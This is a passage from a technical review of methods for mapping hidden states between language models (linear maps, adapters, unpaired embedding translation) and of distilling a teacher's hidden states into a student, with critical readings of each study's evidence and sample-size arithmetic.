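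On 300 test prompts, the target's true state was the closest one to the converted state 81–85% of the time, compared with 69–76% for a version that paired layers by relative depth. The gains were largest between model families. The learned weights mostly fell near the same relative depth but were spread over several neighbouring layers.

Sudakov and colleagues conclude that the correspondence between layers is inherently many-to-many. One of their tests is weak evidence for this, because they seem to have removed source layers from a finished map without retraining it, which would damage almost any map. Versions of the map that used the same weights for every prompt also did clearly worse, so part of the gain probably came from adjusting the weights to each prompt rather than from mixing layers.

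An outsider who sees only one layer of a closed teacher could still use such a mixture to predict the teacher's vector from all of the student's layers. The reverse wouldn't work, because mixing teacher layers to predict the student's vector requires access to more than one of them.

### Joining a recurrent model to a transformer

In the most detailed test across architectures, Kotama and colleagues joined Tulu-Pythia-6.9b, a transformer, to RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent model. RWKV carries forward a fixed-size summary that it updates with each new token, instead of looking back at earlier tokens.

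The two models were deliberately chosen to be easy to map between. Both have 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and the same tokenizer, and both were first trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text. Tokens could therefore be paired exactly, and each layer had an obvious counterpart.

Their adapter has an encoder and a decoder for each model. The encoders convert hidden states into a shared 4,096-dimensional space, and the decoders convert them back. Training optimized the adapter to reconstruct each model's own states and to give the two models' states for the same token similar encodings, but it did not directly optimize converting one model's states into the other's. All 32 layers shared one adapter with 268.5 million parameters, though each layer had its own averages and scales. The training data were about 232,000 token positions from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers.

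The table shows explained variance on other Alpaca text:

| Conversion | Into Pythia | Into RWKV |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, from the other model, all 32 layers | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Adapter, from the other model, five layers | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Affine map, from the other model, same five layers | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Adapter, from the same model, all 32 layers | 0.71 | 0.70 |

When Kotama and colleagues shuffled the tokens so that they no longer corresponded, the adapter's score for converting between models fell to about −0.6. The match therefore depended on what each model computed for a particular token. In the last row, the adapter lost about 30% of the variance even without a change of model, so the difference in architecture can't explain all of the error.

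The adapter's advantage over an affine map is hard to attribute to its nonlinearity because the adapter was trained on 232,000 tokens per layer and each affine map on only 50,400. If the tokens were independent, overfitting alone would make an affine map of this size about 0.04 worse on new text, which is most or all of the gap in one direction and over half of it in the other. An affine map may also be better evidence that two representations are compatible. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) uses only affine maps between architectures because a nonlinear map can warp each region of the space separately, and so force a match between incompatible representations.

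Almost nothing in the similarity scores suggested that the adapter would work. The average CKA between RWKV and Pythia layers with the same number was only 0.05, compared with 0.03 for other pairs. For 26 of RWKV's 32 layers, the most similar Pythia layer was the first or the last. A few very large coordinates may be responsible for these results, since Kotama and colleagues computed CKA on raw states but standardised them for the adapter. Cárdenas Piepereit suspected the same cause when the middle layers of two trained models had a CKA of 0.01–0.02, compared with 0.81–0.82 for untrained versions of the same models.

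Linear maps fitted to every pair of layers didn't distinguish the matching layers either. The average explained variance was 0.87 for pairs of layers with the same number and 0.84 for other pairs. These scores were measured on the data used for fitting, but unrelated states would have scored only about 0.18. An outsider might therefore find a layer that fits reasonably well without finding the true counterpart, if there is one.

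### How well the joined models worked

Kotama and colleagues then stitched the two models together in both directions and tested the combinations on two sets of science questions, ARC-Easy and SciQ, where guessing would score about 25%. On their own, Pythia scored 65.3% on ARC-Easy and 81.0% on SciQ, and RWKV scored 61.8% and 67.0%. The combinations scored:

| Layers from the first model | Pythia then RWKV, ARC-Easy | Pythia then RWKV, SciQ | RWKV then Pythia, ARC-Easy | RWKV then Pythia, SciQ |
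|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.2% | 69.2% | 59.6% | 70.9% |
| 9 | 57.3% | 64.6% | 59.0% | 67.7% |
| 17 | 57.5% | 68.0% | 48.6% | 54.5% |
| 25 | 59.6% | 69.9% | 47.0% | 51.1% |

Every combination did worse than Pythia alone on both tests. Only one did significantly better than RWKV alone, scoring 70.9% on SciQ, and this advantage disappeared under a different scoring method. Pythia may have done better partly because its instruction training covered both kinds of question.

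Some of the loss comes from the adapter rather than the change of model. Passing Pythia's own state through the adapter after five layers reduced its SciQ score from 81.0% to 74.8%. Using RWKV for those five layers reduced it by only another 4 points.

Explained variance predicted accuracy poorly. For RWKV followed by Pythia, explained variance was 0.57 whether the join came after 5 layers or 25, but the SciQ score was 70.9% with the join after 5 layers and 51.1% after 25. Replacing the adapter with an affine map lowered accuracy by 8–23 points in this direction but made little difference when Pythia came first.

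Multiple-choice questions are also forgiving. Perplexity shows much larger losses on text unlike the adapter's training data. The joins in this table came after five layers, and lower is better:

| Model | Alpaca | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV alone | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Pythia alone | 5.2 | 16.2 |
| Pythia then RWKV, adapter | 3.9 | 45.0 |
| Pythia then RWKV, affine map fitted to each kind of text | 3.9 | 21.7 |
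| RWKV then Pythia, adapter | 6.4 | 93.9 |

The adapter was trained only on Alpaca, while WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles. When RWKV was the receiver, an affine map fitted to other WikiText passages did much better than the adapter, so the narrow training data probably caused much of the damage in that direction. In the other direction, even an affine map fitted to WikiText was no better than the adapter.

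With the affine map, the next-token loss on WikiText was 0.65 higher than RWKV's own. Changing architecture did not obviously make the result worse, since Chen and colleagues' stitches from small to large models of the same family raised the receiver's loss by 0.31 to 0.92. But RWKV still ran 27 of its 32 layers here, which made the task easier.

### Retrieval among 32 candidates

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compared four transformers with Mamba, which compresses earlier text into a state of fixed size. The models had 1 to 2 billion parameters and came from different developers. Gabriel and colleagues wrote 160 short texts in eight categories, such as questions, logical reasoning and grammatical nonsense, and averaged each model's final hidden states over the tokens in each text. They fitted linear maps between the models on 128 texts, then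 checked whether each remaining text's converted vector was closest to its true counterpart among 32 candidates.

The maps chose correctly 70–97% of the time, where chance is 3%. The best map was between Mamba and a transformer, SmolLM2. Agreement on each text's nearest neighbour was nevertheless lower for pairs that included Mamba (23%) than for pairs of transformers (39%). On a second set of texts, the rates were 31% and 47%. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that Mamba's states are rotated or scaled differently from the transformers' but are not incompatible with them.

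Retrieval is a weak test of a map, however, because the converted vector only has to be closer to the right candidate than to 31 others. If hidden states varied evenly in 100 directions and a map explained 20% of the variance, a converted state would have a cosine of about 0.45 with its true counterpart and between −0.2 and 0.2 with nearly all the other candidates. Retrieval would succeed almost every time, but the map's output would be far too inaccurate to replace the real hidden state.

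The choice of texts also made the test easier. Each group of 32 had about four texts per category, so recognising the category alone would raise accuracy from 3% to about 25%. Averages over tokens also retain a lot of information about which words a text contains. With a method that rotates all five models into one space, retrieval reached 99% on the token vectors that enter the first layer, before any real processing. Gabriel and colleagues attribute this to shared words. The same method scored only 26–40% in the middle layers, where linear maps scored 56–67%. At the final layer, it failed on mathematical expressions, with 30% correct among ten candidates.

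The claim that Mamba and Pythia, a transformer, agree almost completely is weaker still. Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, split both models' states into features and matched each Mamba feature with whichever of 32,768 Pythia features was most often active on the same tokens. They call 99.98% of the features aligned because their overlap exceeded 0.35, where 1 is perfect. But they chose that threshold after seeing scores of 0.23 to 0.41, and they didn't measure how much overlap would occur by chance. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens would have an overlap of 0.33.

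### Different widths, tokenizers and kinds of attention

Ognev and colleagues' four models come from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. All are transformers with 1 to 2 billion parameters, but their tokenizers differ, and Gemma has a width of 1,152 while the others have 2,048. Linear maps between the models, fitted on 1.7 million token positions at about 85% of their depth, explained 61% of the variance on average. This is as high as the figures for RWKV and Pythia, even though the four models are less conveniently matched. However, the layers and amounts of data were different.

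They also trained a shared dictionary of features, with an encoder and decoder for each model. Converting states through it explained 73–75% of the variance, but this comparison favours the dictionary because the target model's own state helped to choose the active features and set the scale of the converted state. That state would not be available in a real conversion.

In a fairer test that used only the source model's state and a fixed scale, Ognev and colleagues put the converted states into the target model and ran its remaining layers. Next-token loss scored 0.94, where 0 means replacing every hidden state with the average one and 1 means the intact model. The target's own states scored 0.95–0.97 when passed through the dictionary. Because the zero point is a very badly damaged model, a score of 0.94 can still mean noticeably worse predictions. The KL divergence from the intact model's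 predictions was 0.45–0.65, about twice as high as with the target's own states.

They later added Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four layers use linear attention, a mechanism related to RWKV's that needs less compute. They kept the dictionary fixed and trained only a new encoder and decoder. The features' activity in Qwen3.5 correlated with their activity in the original models at 0.784, compared with 0.785 for ordinary transformers added the same way. When they instead used a linear map to convert a new model's states into those of an original model, the dictionary kept 67% of its normal performance for Qwen3.5 and 69% for Gemma.

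This is probably the best evidence that the kind of attention makes little difference to a map. But it covers only one hybrid model, whose developer also made one of the four original models, so similar training data may have helped. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) reports a related system for five models, in which adding a new model means fitting a pair of linear adapters on matched text.

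### Injecting one model's state into another

Cárdenas Piepereit tested whether a converted state changes what the receiving model writes, using Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5-base. The first three are ordinary language models, which attend only to earlier tokens, while FLAN-T5's encoder attends to the whole text at once. A small nonlinear network converted middle-layer states for whole questions. It identified the right question among 20 candidates 45–50% of the time for three pairs of ordinary language models, but only 5% of the time, the chance rate, from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5.

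The main experiment, whose success criterion Cárdenas Piepereit fixed in advance, used the three successful pairs:

1. Run a question through the source model and convert its state.
2. Give the target model only the prompt "Answer:", and replace the last token's hidden state with the converted one at a middle layer.
3. Let the target write 25 tokens, then check which of 20 questions its text most resembles in the target's own hidden states.
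4. Repeat with the converted state of a wrong question as a control.

Each pair had 30 trials, with three random seeds for each of ten questions. For the map from Qwen2 to Phi-3, the text most resembled the right question in seven trials, compared with none in the control. Both pairs with Mistral as the target had no successes, compared with one in the control.

The positive result is fragile. Its p-value was 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs. The test also treated all 30 trials as independent, although each question appeared three times, so the seven successes could have come from as few as three questions. The content transferred only loosely. For example, after receiving the state for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle.

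The paper concludes that causal transfer depends on architecture, but the experiment doesn't really isolate architecture. All three pairs consisted of ordinary transformers, and the FLAN-T5 encoder, the clearest architectural contrast, was not included. Mistral also differed from Phi-3 in size and instruction training, and the chosen layer may have been less suitable for it. Cárdenas Piepereit acknowledges these alternatives. A useful control would be to inject Mistral's own state for each question. If that also failed, the problem would be the injection method rather than the map.

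### How far anyone has tested an unknown teacher

All of these researchers knew the design of both models. Kotama and colleagues matched width, depth and tokenizer. Ognev and colleagues chose a similar relative depth in every model, and Sudakov and colleagues could train on every layer of both models. None of them tried to fit a map using only the vectors of a model whose identity was hidden.

This makes little difference to fitting the map, because the inputs to the least-squares formula would be the same either way. An outsider would be at a disadvantage in pairing tokens and choosing a layer, but the evidence suggests that both are manageable if the tokenizer is available. Without the tokenizer, an outsider would have to rely on much less data from each text.

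The quality of the fit is far less certain. The models in this section had at most about 9 billion parameters, and none used expert routing, which many large models now use to send each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks. Two similar tokens can pass through different experts, which might make their hidden states differ in ways that a single matrix can't capture, but these experiments didn't test this. They also paired models of fairly similar size, often with overlapping training data, whereas a closed teacher may be many times larger than its student and trained partly on private text.

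## How many paired examples a map needs

The number of paired examples needed to fit a map depends mostly on the width of the model the map starts from, the error that the best affine map would leave, and how independent the pairs are. These factors therefore also largely determine how many queries are needed when the teacher is closed.

### The arithmetic of least squares

A full affine map between two models of width 4,096 has about 16.8 million parameters (4,096 × 4,096 weights and 4,096 shifts), but fitting it takes far fewer paired tokens. Each output coordinate depends on only 4,097 of those parameters, and each paired token gives one equation for each output coordinate. If an affine map related the two models exactly, 4,097 paired tokens would normally determine it.

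The number of paired tokens needed does not depend on the width of the receiving model. A map from a student of width 1,024 to a teacher of width 4,096 needs 1,025 tokens, while the reverse map needs 4,097, although both have about 4.2 million parameters.

In practice even the best affine map leaves some error, which we can treat as noise. Let $p$ be the number of parameters per output coordinate and $n$ the number of independent tokens. If the hidden states are roughly Gaussian, ordinary least squares multiplies the variance of the error on new tokens by about

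$$1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}.$$

Suppose that the best affine map would explain 60% of the variance, which is about what the better maps between language models achieved. With $p = 4{,}097$, the fitted map would do as follows:

| Independent tokens | Error multiplied by | Explained variance on new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4,200 | 41 | −15.5 |
| 8,194 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| 40,970 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| 409,700 | 1.01 | 0.60 |

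With 4,200 tokens, the map fits its training data almost perfectly but does far worse on new text than predicting the mean would. It fits by putting huge weights on directions in which the hidden states barely vary, and those weights magnify the noise.

### Maps with less freedom

A ridge penalty prevents most of this damage. If $v_i$ are the variances along the sender's principal components and $\lambda$ is the penalty, the map behaves as if each output coordinate had only

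$$\sum_i \frac{n v_i}{n v_i + \lambda}$$

free weights. Say that 200 components have a variance of 1 and the other 3,896 have a variance of 0.01. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.1n$ then leaves the equivalent of about 536 weights instead of 4,096. The price is bias, since the penalty shrinks the contribution of each strong component by 9% and that of each faint one by 91%.

One can also keep only the 200 strongest components of the sender's hidden states, so that 201 paired tokens determine the map. Finding these components requires many hidden states from the sender but no pairs. However, the map ignores everything outside those 200 directions.

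Allowing only rotations helps because a rotation can't stretch anything, so it can't magnify noise. This would explain Maiorca and colleagues' good results with rotations when anchors were scarce. A rotation has half as many free parameters as a general linear map, but without noise it takes almost as many tokens to find, because a pair gives no information about directions at right angles to it.

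### Tokens from the same passage

The formula counts independent tokens, which tokens from one passage are not. Suppose that two tokens from the same passage have a correlation of $a$ in their hidden states and $b$ in the map's errors. As a rough rule, $m$ tokens from that passage are then worth only

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)ab}$$

independent ones. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.2, a passage of 500 tokens is worth about 24. Matching 40,970 independent tokens would take about 860,000 tokens from 1,700 passages. The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, but many short passages are clearly better than a few long ones. The test tokens should also come from separate passages, or the map will look better than it is.

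### Measured curves for images and text

The best curves of accuracy against the number of pairs come from a different problem, matching an image encoder to a text encoder. In that problem, each image and each caption has one vector, so a thousand pairs means a thousand captioned images.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, matched CT scans of the chest to radiologists' reports. They averaged a language model's middle-layer hidden states over each report and fitted a ridge regression from the scan vectors to the report vectors. A classifier trained only on reports then had to detect 18 findings in the converted scans. The table shows its AUROC, the chance that a scan with a finding gets a higher score than one without it, where guessing gives 0.5. The last column is for a classifier trained directly on the same scans, with labels taken from their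 reports:

| Pairs | Converted scans | No map |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.687 | – |
| 100 | 0.727 | 0.698 |
| 200 | 0.754 | 0.735 |
| 400 | 0.782 | 0.767 |
| 1,600 | 0.809 | 0.806 |
| 5,994 | 0.824 | – |

With 200 pairs, the map did better than CT-CLIP, which scored 0.733 after training on scans and reports from about 20,000 patients. But the classifier without a map did about as well as CT-CLIP, so much of the performance came from the frozen image encoder. With 1,600 pairs, the map added almost nothing.

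Unpaired data can partly make up for missing pairs. In *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport*, Kordes and Dorent (2026) used 500 captioned photos as anchors, along with about 29,000 unpaired photos and captions. They described every item by its similarities to the anchors and looked for the best overall assignment of photos to captions. Each caption had to receive an equal share, so that no single caption could match hundreds of photos. They then trained two small encoders on the result. The encoders ranked the right caption for a new photo first among 400 in 37% of cases, compared with 22% after training on the 500 pairs alone. By about 8,000 pairs, the unpaired data no longer helped.

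*SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) fits a linear map to the pairs, then uses it to guide training on unpaired data. It did almost as well as Kordes and Dorent's method on these photos, at 36%. On the CT scans, it did worse than plain ridge regression, scoring 0.702 with 1,600 pairs.

A method based on canonical correlations found the right caption only 1% of the time with 500 pairs. This is expected because each encoder has 384 coordinates. With 768 weights to choose and only 500 pairs, the method can find perfectly correlated directions even in noise.

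### Forecasting the number from a pilot

How many pairs does it take to see that two models share a direction at all? Sun and colleagues answered this with a result from random-matrix theory. Keep $d$ principal components in each model, and let $r$ be the squared canonical correlation that unlimited data would show for some shared direction. The direction becomes detectable only with more than

$$n^* = d\left(1+\frac{1}{r}\right)$$

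pairs. They used $d = 64$. A direction with a correlation of 0.87 then needs about 149 pairs, and one with a correlation of 0.26 needs about 1,000.

The threshold is high because small samples produce large correlations by chance. With 200 pairs and 64 components, two unrelated models would show canonical correlations of up to about 0.93. A true correlation of 0.87 would appear as about 0.96, only slightly above that chance level. The theory assumes idealised data, but it predicted the observed squared correlations with a median error of 0.016 across 2,550 combinations of CT encoders, text models and sample sizes.

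The pilot study works like this:

1. Collect 200 pairs and compute the canonical correlations.
2. Discard those that noise could have produced.
3. Correct the rest for the inflation caused by the small sample, which gives an estimate of $r$ for each direction.
4. Add up these estimates to score the encoder, and compute $n^*$ for each direction.

The score was a good guide to which image encoder to use. Its rank correlation with accuracy at 1,600 pairs, measured across 15 encoders, had a median of 0.81 over five pilots.

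The pilot is less useful for forecasting how many pairs one needs. A direction can pass step 2 with 200 pairs only if its threshold is below 200, so the pilot cannot forecast a need for more pairs than it already has. Sun and colleagues used data from 2,024 patients to find the thresholds for all nine shared directions, and these ranged from 145 to 1,032 pairs.

### Translation without any pairs

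Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did without pairs altogether. Their method, vec2vec, translates text embeddings (one vector per passage) from one model to another, using different texts for the two models. Small networks convert embeddings into a shared space and from there into either model's coordinates. Training combines four losses:

- An adversarial loss trains a second network to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and penalises the translator when it succeeds.
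- A reconstruction loss penalises changes to an embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own model.
- A cycle loss, $\|F_2(F_1(x)) - x\|^2$, does the same for an embedding that goes to the other model, through $F_1$, and back, through $F_2$.
- The last loss penalises changes in the dot products between embeddings.

A translator could swap passages about cats with passages about tax law and still satisfy the adversarial loss, if the overall distribution of embeddings looked right. Preserving dot products rules out most such swaps. When Jha and colleagues removed the dot-product loss or the cycle loss, the translator almost never found the right match.

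With a million embeddings from each model, the complete method worked well. Between encoders built on different base models, the true counterpart was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated embedding 82–100% of the time. Between a small encoder of width 768 and a much larger one of width 2,560, it was the closest of 1,024 candidates 88–92% of the time.

However, the method needs a lot of data. Accuracy was 1% with 10,000 embeddings from one of the two models, 81% with 50,000 and 92% with 500,000. Training is also unreliable, since only 3 of 15 runs between unrelated encoders converged. On medical text, which was unlike the training data, accuracy between unrelated encoders fell to 1–60%.

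Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, got similar or better results with a nearly orthogonal linear map and about 26,000 sentences per model:

1. Subtract each model's average embedding and scale every embedding to length 1.
2. Sort each model's embeddings into 20 clusters. Match the clusters across models by finding the pairing that makes the two tables of similarities between cluster centres agree best. Repeat this 30 times, because a single matching is often wrong.
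3. Use the matched centres as anchors to describe every embedding. Pair each embedding from the first model with the average of the 50 most similar ones from the second, and fit a rotation to these makeshift pairs.
4. Apply the map, find new neighbours, refit, and average the new map with the old one. After many rounds, make one final correction using 500 clusters.

The method ranked the correct match first among 8,192 candidates 96–100% of the time. For one pair of encoders, it sometimes found a worse map, which still ranked the correct match first about 90% of the time.

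This is strong evidence that the two models share geometry beyond close neighbours, because matching 20 cluster centres by their mutual similarities can only work if the models agree on how broad topics relate. But retrieval accuracy overstates how accurate the maps are. After centring, the average cosine between a converted embedding and its true counterpart was between 0.49 and 0.71. Squaring these values gives a rough explained variance of only 24–50%.

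Text encoders are also a favourable case because most of them learn by contrastive training, for which Huh and colleagues' idealised proof predicts that two models differ only by a rotation. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, found much the same with CLIP and similar models, which train contrastively on images and captions. After centring, a rotation fitted only to two models' image vectors also aligned their text vectors, and about 30% of the data was enough to fit it reliably.

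### Where unpaired alignment fails

Unpaired alignment is much less accurate between images and text. In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) built on Dar's cluster matching and tested 21 combinations of vision and language models on the standard COCO collection of captioned photos. They measured the share of wrong candidates that were closer to the converted vector than the right one was, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.154, so with 400 candidates, about 61 wrong ones would rank ahead of the right one. CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs, scored 0.0006.

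Still, this was a useful starting point, since other methods needed 100 to 500 pairs to match what Schnaus and colleagues achieved with none. With 20 pairs or fewer, their method's error was at least 14 times lower than the best alternative's, but a simple rotation did nearly as well with 1,000.

Sun and colleagues tried a similar method on five datasets, and it succeeded only on COCO. On CT scans, all 56 combinations of encoders stayed near chance, although the strongest shared direction had a correlation of 0.87. The method failed on the scans because the shared directions held only 0.5–10.5% of the variance in the scan vectors. Unpaired methods compare distances, which depend mainly on the directions with the most variance, and in the CT data those directions had little to do with the reports. When Sun and colleagues stretched the shared directions eightfold, the error on three CT combinations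 fell from 0.50 to 0.32. Shrinking the shared directions on COCO to a quarter of their size raised the error there to 0.49.

Some of the maps for the stretched data were mirror images of the correct one. If a cloud of vectors were perfectly symmetric along some direction, no unpaired method could distinguish the two ends of that direction. Real clouds are lopsided, and Sun and colleagues used this asymmetry to correct all four mirrored maps on CT without pairs.

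Kordes and Dorent found that unpaired methods performed near chance on their encoders. They concluded that independently trained encoders share too little structure to be aligned without supervision, which is too broad given the results for text encoders. The finding also conflicts less with Schnaus and colleagues' results than it seems to, because Kordes and Dorent counted only exact or near-exact matches, which a coarse alignment rarely produces. Schnaus and colleagues found that CKA predicts well whether unpaired alignment will succeed, but computing CKA requires pairs.

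Only one of these studies joined networks at an internal layer. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, trained pairs of identical small image classifiers and searched for the rotation that made their hidden states overlap most. With 1,024 images, the joined networks scored 72.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.5% when the rotation was fitted to known pairs. The method often still needed anchors for more complex vectors, such as those from CLIP.

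### What carries over to single tokens

The least-squares arithmetic applies directly to token states because it doesn't depend on what the vectors describe. The detection threshold probably applies too, if one counts only independent tokens. Using all 4,096 coordinates in each model, detecting a direction with a correlation of 0.5 would take about 20,500 independent tokens.

The results with a few hundred pairs mostly don't carry over. A ridge map fitted to 200 pairs has rank at most 200, so its output can vary in at most 200 directions. That may be enough to recognise a finding in a scan or pick the right caption from a list, but a language model's later layers may need many more. An outsider who can see token states also has less need for methods designed for few pairs, since 100 passages of 500 tokens give 50,000 pairs. If the correlations are as high as in the earlier example, those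 pairs would be equivalent to only about 2,400 independent tokens, so a ridge penalty would still be important.

This outsider doesn't need unpaired translation, because anyone who chooses the text can run it through both models. Unpaired translation is evidence that models of the same kind can share enough structure to determine a map, but so far that evidence comes from whole passages and small image classifiers. Token states may be harder to align without pairs, because language models don't usually learn by contrastive training and a few very large coordinates can dominate their hidden states, much as the unshared directions did in the CT scans.

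When paired examples are available, the number of tokens is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Ognev and colleagues fitted maps between language models with at most 2,048 coordinates, using 1.7 million token positions, and the maps explained 61% of the variance. Even if those tokens were so correlated that they were equivalent to only 85,000 independent ones, the limited sample would account for about one percentage point of the missing 39%. Nearly all the rest is error that no affine map between those layers could remove, even with more pairs.

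## Training a student to match the teacher's hidden states

Changing the student's weights through distillation might remove the error that the best affine map leaves, which more paired text can't do. The map only transforms what the student already computes, whereas distillation brings the student's computation closer to the teacher's. For example, a student that confuses two legal terms might learn the difference from the teacher's hidden states.

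Training also requires more of the teacher's hidden states than fitting a map does. An experimenter can fit a map once, on a fixed sample of tokens, but a hidden-state loss needs the teacher's hidden states for every token it covers during training.

### The parts of the loss

*OPRD* names FitNets, which Romero and colleagues published in 2015, as an early example of training a student on a teacher's intermediate layers. A typical loss of this kind is

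$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|M|\,n}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\ \sum_{t=1}^{n} \big\|h^{S}_{i,t}\,P_i - h^{T}_{j,t}\big\|^2,$$

where $M$ is a list of paired layers, $h^S_{i,t}$ is the student's hidden state for token $t$ at layer $i$, $h^T_{j,t}$ is the teacher's at layer $j$, and $P_i$ is the projector.

Experimenters usually pair layers by relative depth. The rule in *OPRD*, for instance, pairs layer 14 of a 28-layer student with layer 18 of a 36-layer teacher. The projector handles the difference in width. *KDFP* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) uses a single projector for all layers, a 2,048 by 2,560 matrix with 5.2 million weights. Some losses first scale both vectors to length 1, so that only their directions matter. If the tokenizers differ, $t$ must run over the places in the text where a token ends in both models.

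This loss sends no gradient to the student's output head, which comes after all the hidden states. Many methods therefore add a loss on the output probabilities or on the next token.

### What a projector can absorb

The loss falls if the student's hidden states improve, but it also falls if the projector gets better at converting them. Some of the projector's improvement is useful, because the student doesn't need to use the teacher's coordinates if the projector can learn a rotation between the two.

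A flexible projector can even compute features that the student was supposed to learn. Suppose that one student coordinate is −1 for negated sentences and 1 for others, and another is 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". The teacher represents sentiment, which is the product of the two, so "not bad" gives $(-1)\times(-1) = 1$. If all four combinations are equally common, the product is uncorrelated with either coordinate. The best linear projector therefore explains none of it, and the student must still learn the product to reduce the loss. A projector with a hidden layer can compute the product exactly, so the loss drops to zero without the student learning it. When the experimenter discards the projector after training, the student still can't recognize "not bad" as praise.

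Linear projectors can't do this, but they can amplify weak signals. If the student encodes "legal" along some direction with a signal a hundred times weaker than the teacher's, the projector can multiply it by a hundred. The loss is then low, although the original signal may be too weak for the student's later layers to use. If the experimenter also trains a projector on the teacher's side, both projectors can map every input to zero, so their outputs match perfectly.

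Freezing the projector, the obvious remedy, makes no difference at first. The gradient at the student's hidden state is proportional to $(h^S P - h^T)P^\top$, which depends on the current $P$, not on whether $P$ will change later. The two approaches diverge as training continues, because a trained projector adapts to the student's changes while a frozen one requires the student to fit the original mapping.

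### Trained, fixed and random projectors

Swift and Psounis suspected that projectors trained during distillation absorb knowledge meant for the student, and compared them with fixed ones. The teacher was Pythia 2.8B and the student was the already trained Pythia 1.4B, which they trained further on 100 million tokens of educational web text. One kind of fixed projector was a linear autoencoder that they had trained beforehand, and the other was random. The table shows accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text, in two rounds with slightly different output losses:

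| Training | Early round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original student) | 41.64% | – |
| Projector trained with the student | 41.26–41.31% | 41.60% |
| Projector trained beforehand, then frozen | 41.67% | 41.50% |
| Random projector, frozen | 41.67% | 41.50% |
| Output probabilities only, no hidden states | – | 41.51% |

Fixed projectors scored slightly higher in one round and slightly lower in the other. Each figure comes from one run, and with about 10,000 questions the sampling error alone is about half a point, larger than any gap in the table. None of the trained projectors beat the original student.

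The comparison may not have tested fixed projectors. Random and pretrained projectors gave the same accuracy to four digits, whether they converted the student's states or the teacher's. That would be very unlikely if the hidden-state loss had changed the student much, so the loss probably had almost no effect when the projector was fixed. In the later round, the pretrained projector had also learned only to reconstruct the student's own states, so nothing had aligned it with the teacher.

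The absorption hypothesis therefore remains open. *OPRD* reports that training the projector along with the student did worse than freezing it, the opposite of the later round's result. Swift and Psounis' main experiment, which used trained projectors and nine other benchmarks, also provides some circumstantial evidence. TED, an older method which trains and then discards nearly 600 million temporary parameters, scored 41.5% on average, below the original student's 42.4%. Swift and Psounis' own method, with 5.2 million temporary parameters, scored 43.6%. But the two methods also differ in several other ways.

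The best result, 43.6%, came from matching the outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts as well as the hidden states. Matching the hidden states alone gave 42.9%, and matching only output probabilities gave 42.3%. The last figure is somewhat suspect because the student trained on output probabilities had practically identical scores on every benchmark when a 6.9B teacher replaced the 2.8B one. The advantage of matching hidden states disappeared with more data. After 500 million tokens, the best method from the shorter run and ordinary training without a teacher both scored 42.6%.

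### Doing without a projector

One can avoid the problem by comparing relations instead of coordinates. The loss then asks the distances between inputs in the student to match those in the teacher, much as relative representations compare similarities to anchors. Davey and Broman (2026), in *SilverSpoon-KD*, tried this with two image classifiers of different design, a ResNet-50 teacher and a VGG-11 student, on 100 classes of small pictures:

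| Student trained with | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 65.2% |
| Distances between inputs | 70.4% |
| Angles between inputs | 71.0% |
| Hidden states, through a projector | 72.8% |
| Output probabilities | 73.7% |
| Teacher | 77.8% |

Every signal from the teacher helped, but the ordinary method of matching output probabilities did best. In the earlier study that this experiment replicated, a student trained only on labels reached 71.3%, so Davey and Broman's baseline was weak and the gains they report are probably too large.

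### A frozen bridge between two sizes of Qwen

*OPRD* includes one of the more detailed tests with language models that differ in depth and width. The teacher was Qwen3-4B, with 36 layers and a width of 2,560, and the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with 28 layers and a width of 2,048. Both models are transformers from the same family and use the same tokenizer, although *OPRD* calls this setting cross-architecture.

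The experimenters first built two projectors for each layer, keeping both models frozen, in a method called OPRD-Bridge. For the teacher's projector, they used the student's answers to 2,000 maths problems to find the eight principal components along which the teacher's hidden states varied most. For the student's projector, they fitted a linear map from the student's hidden state to the teacher's values on those eight components. They then froze both projectors and trained the student to bring its eight values closer to the teacher's. The student wrote the training answers itself, and the teacher processed the same text. The loss covered all 28 student layers and the last 2,000 tokens of each answer.

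Before distillation, the projected vectors had an average cosine similarity of 95.0%. The similarity fell as the experimenters kept more components, to 87.9% with 256 and 77.0% with 2,048. *OPRD* concludes that the models share only a few directions and that the rest is architecture-specific noise that the student shouldn't learn.

This conclusion seems too strong. A direction that the map predicts badly could be noise, but it could also be something the teacher computes and the student has not yet learned, which is what distillation is meant to teach. Keeping only the eight best-matched components largely limits training to what the student already computes, and it leaves at least 2,040 of the student's 2,048 directions at each layer without direct supervision.

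The student improved nonetheless. The next table averages three sets of competition maths problems, 143 problems in all, with 16 attempts at each. Output matching here means that the teacher's probabilities grade the tokens of the student's own answers:

| Student | Correct attempts | Solved at least once | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.8% | – | 14,550 |
| Output matching, one token per position | 15.3% | 30.8% | 16,020 |
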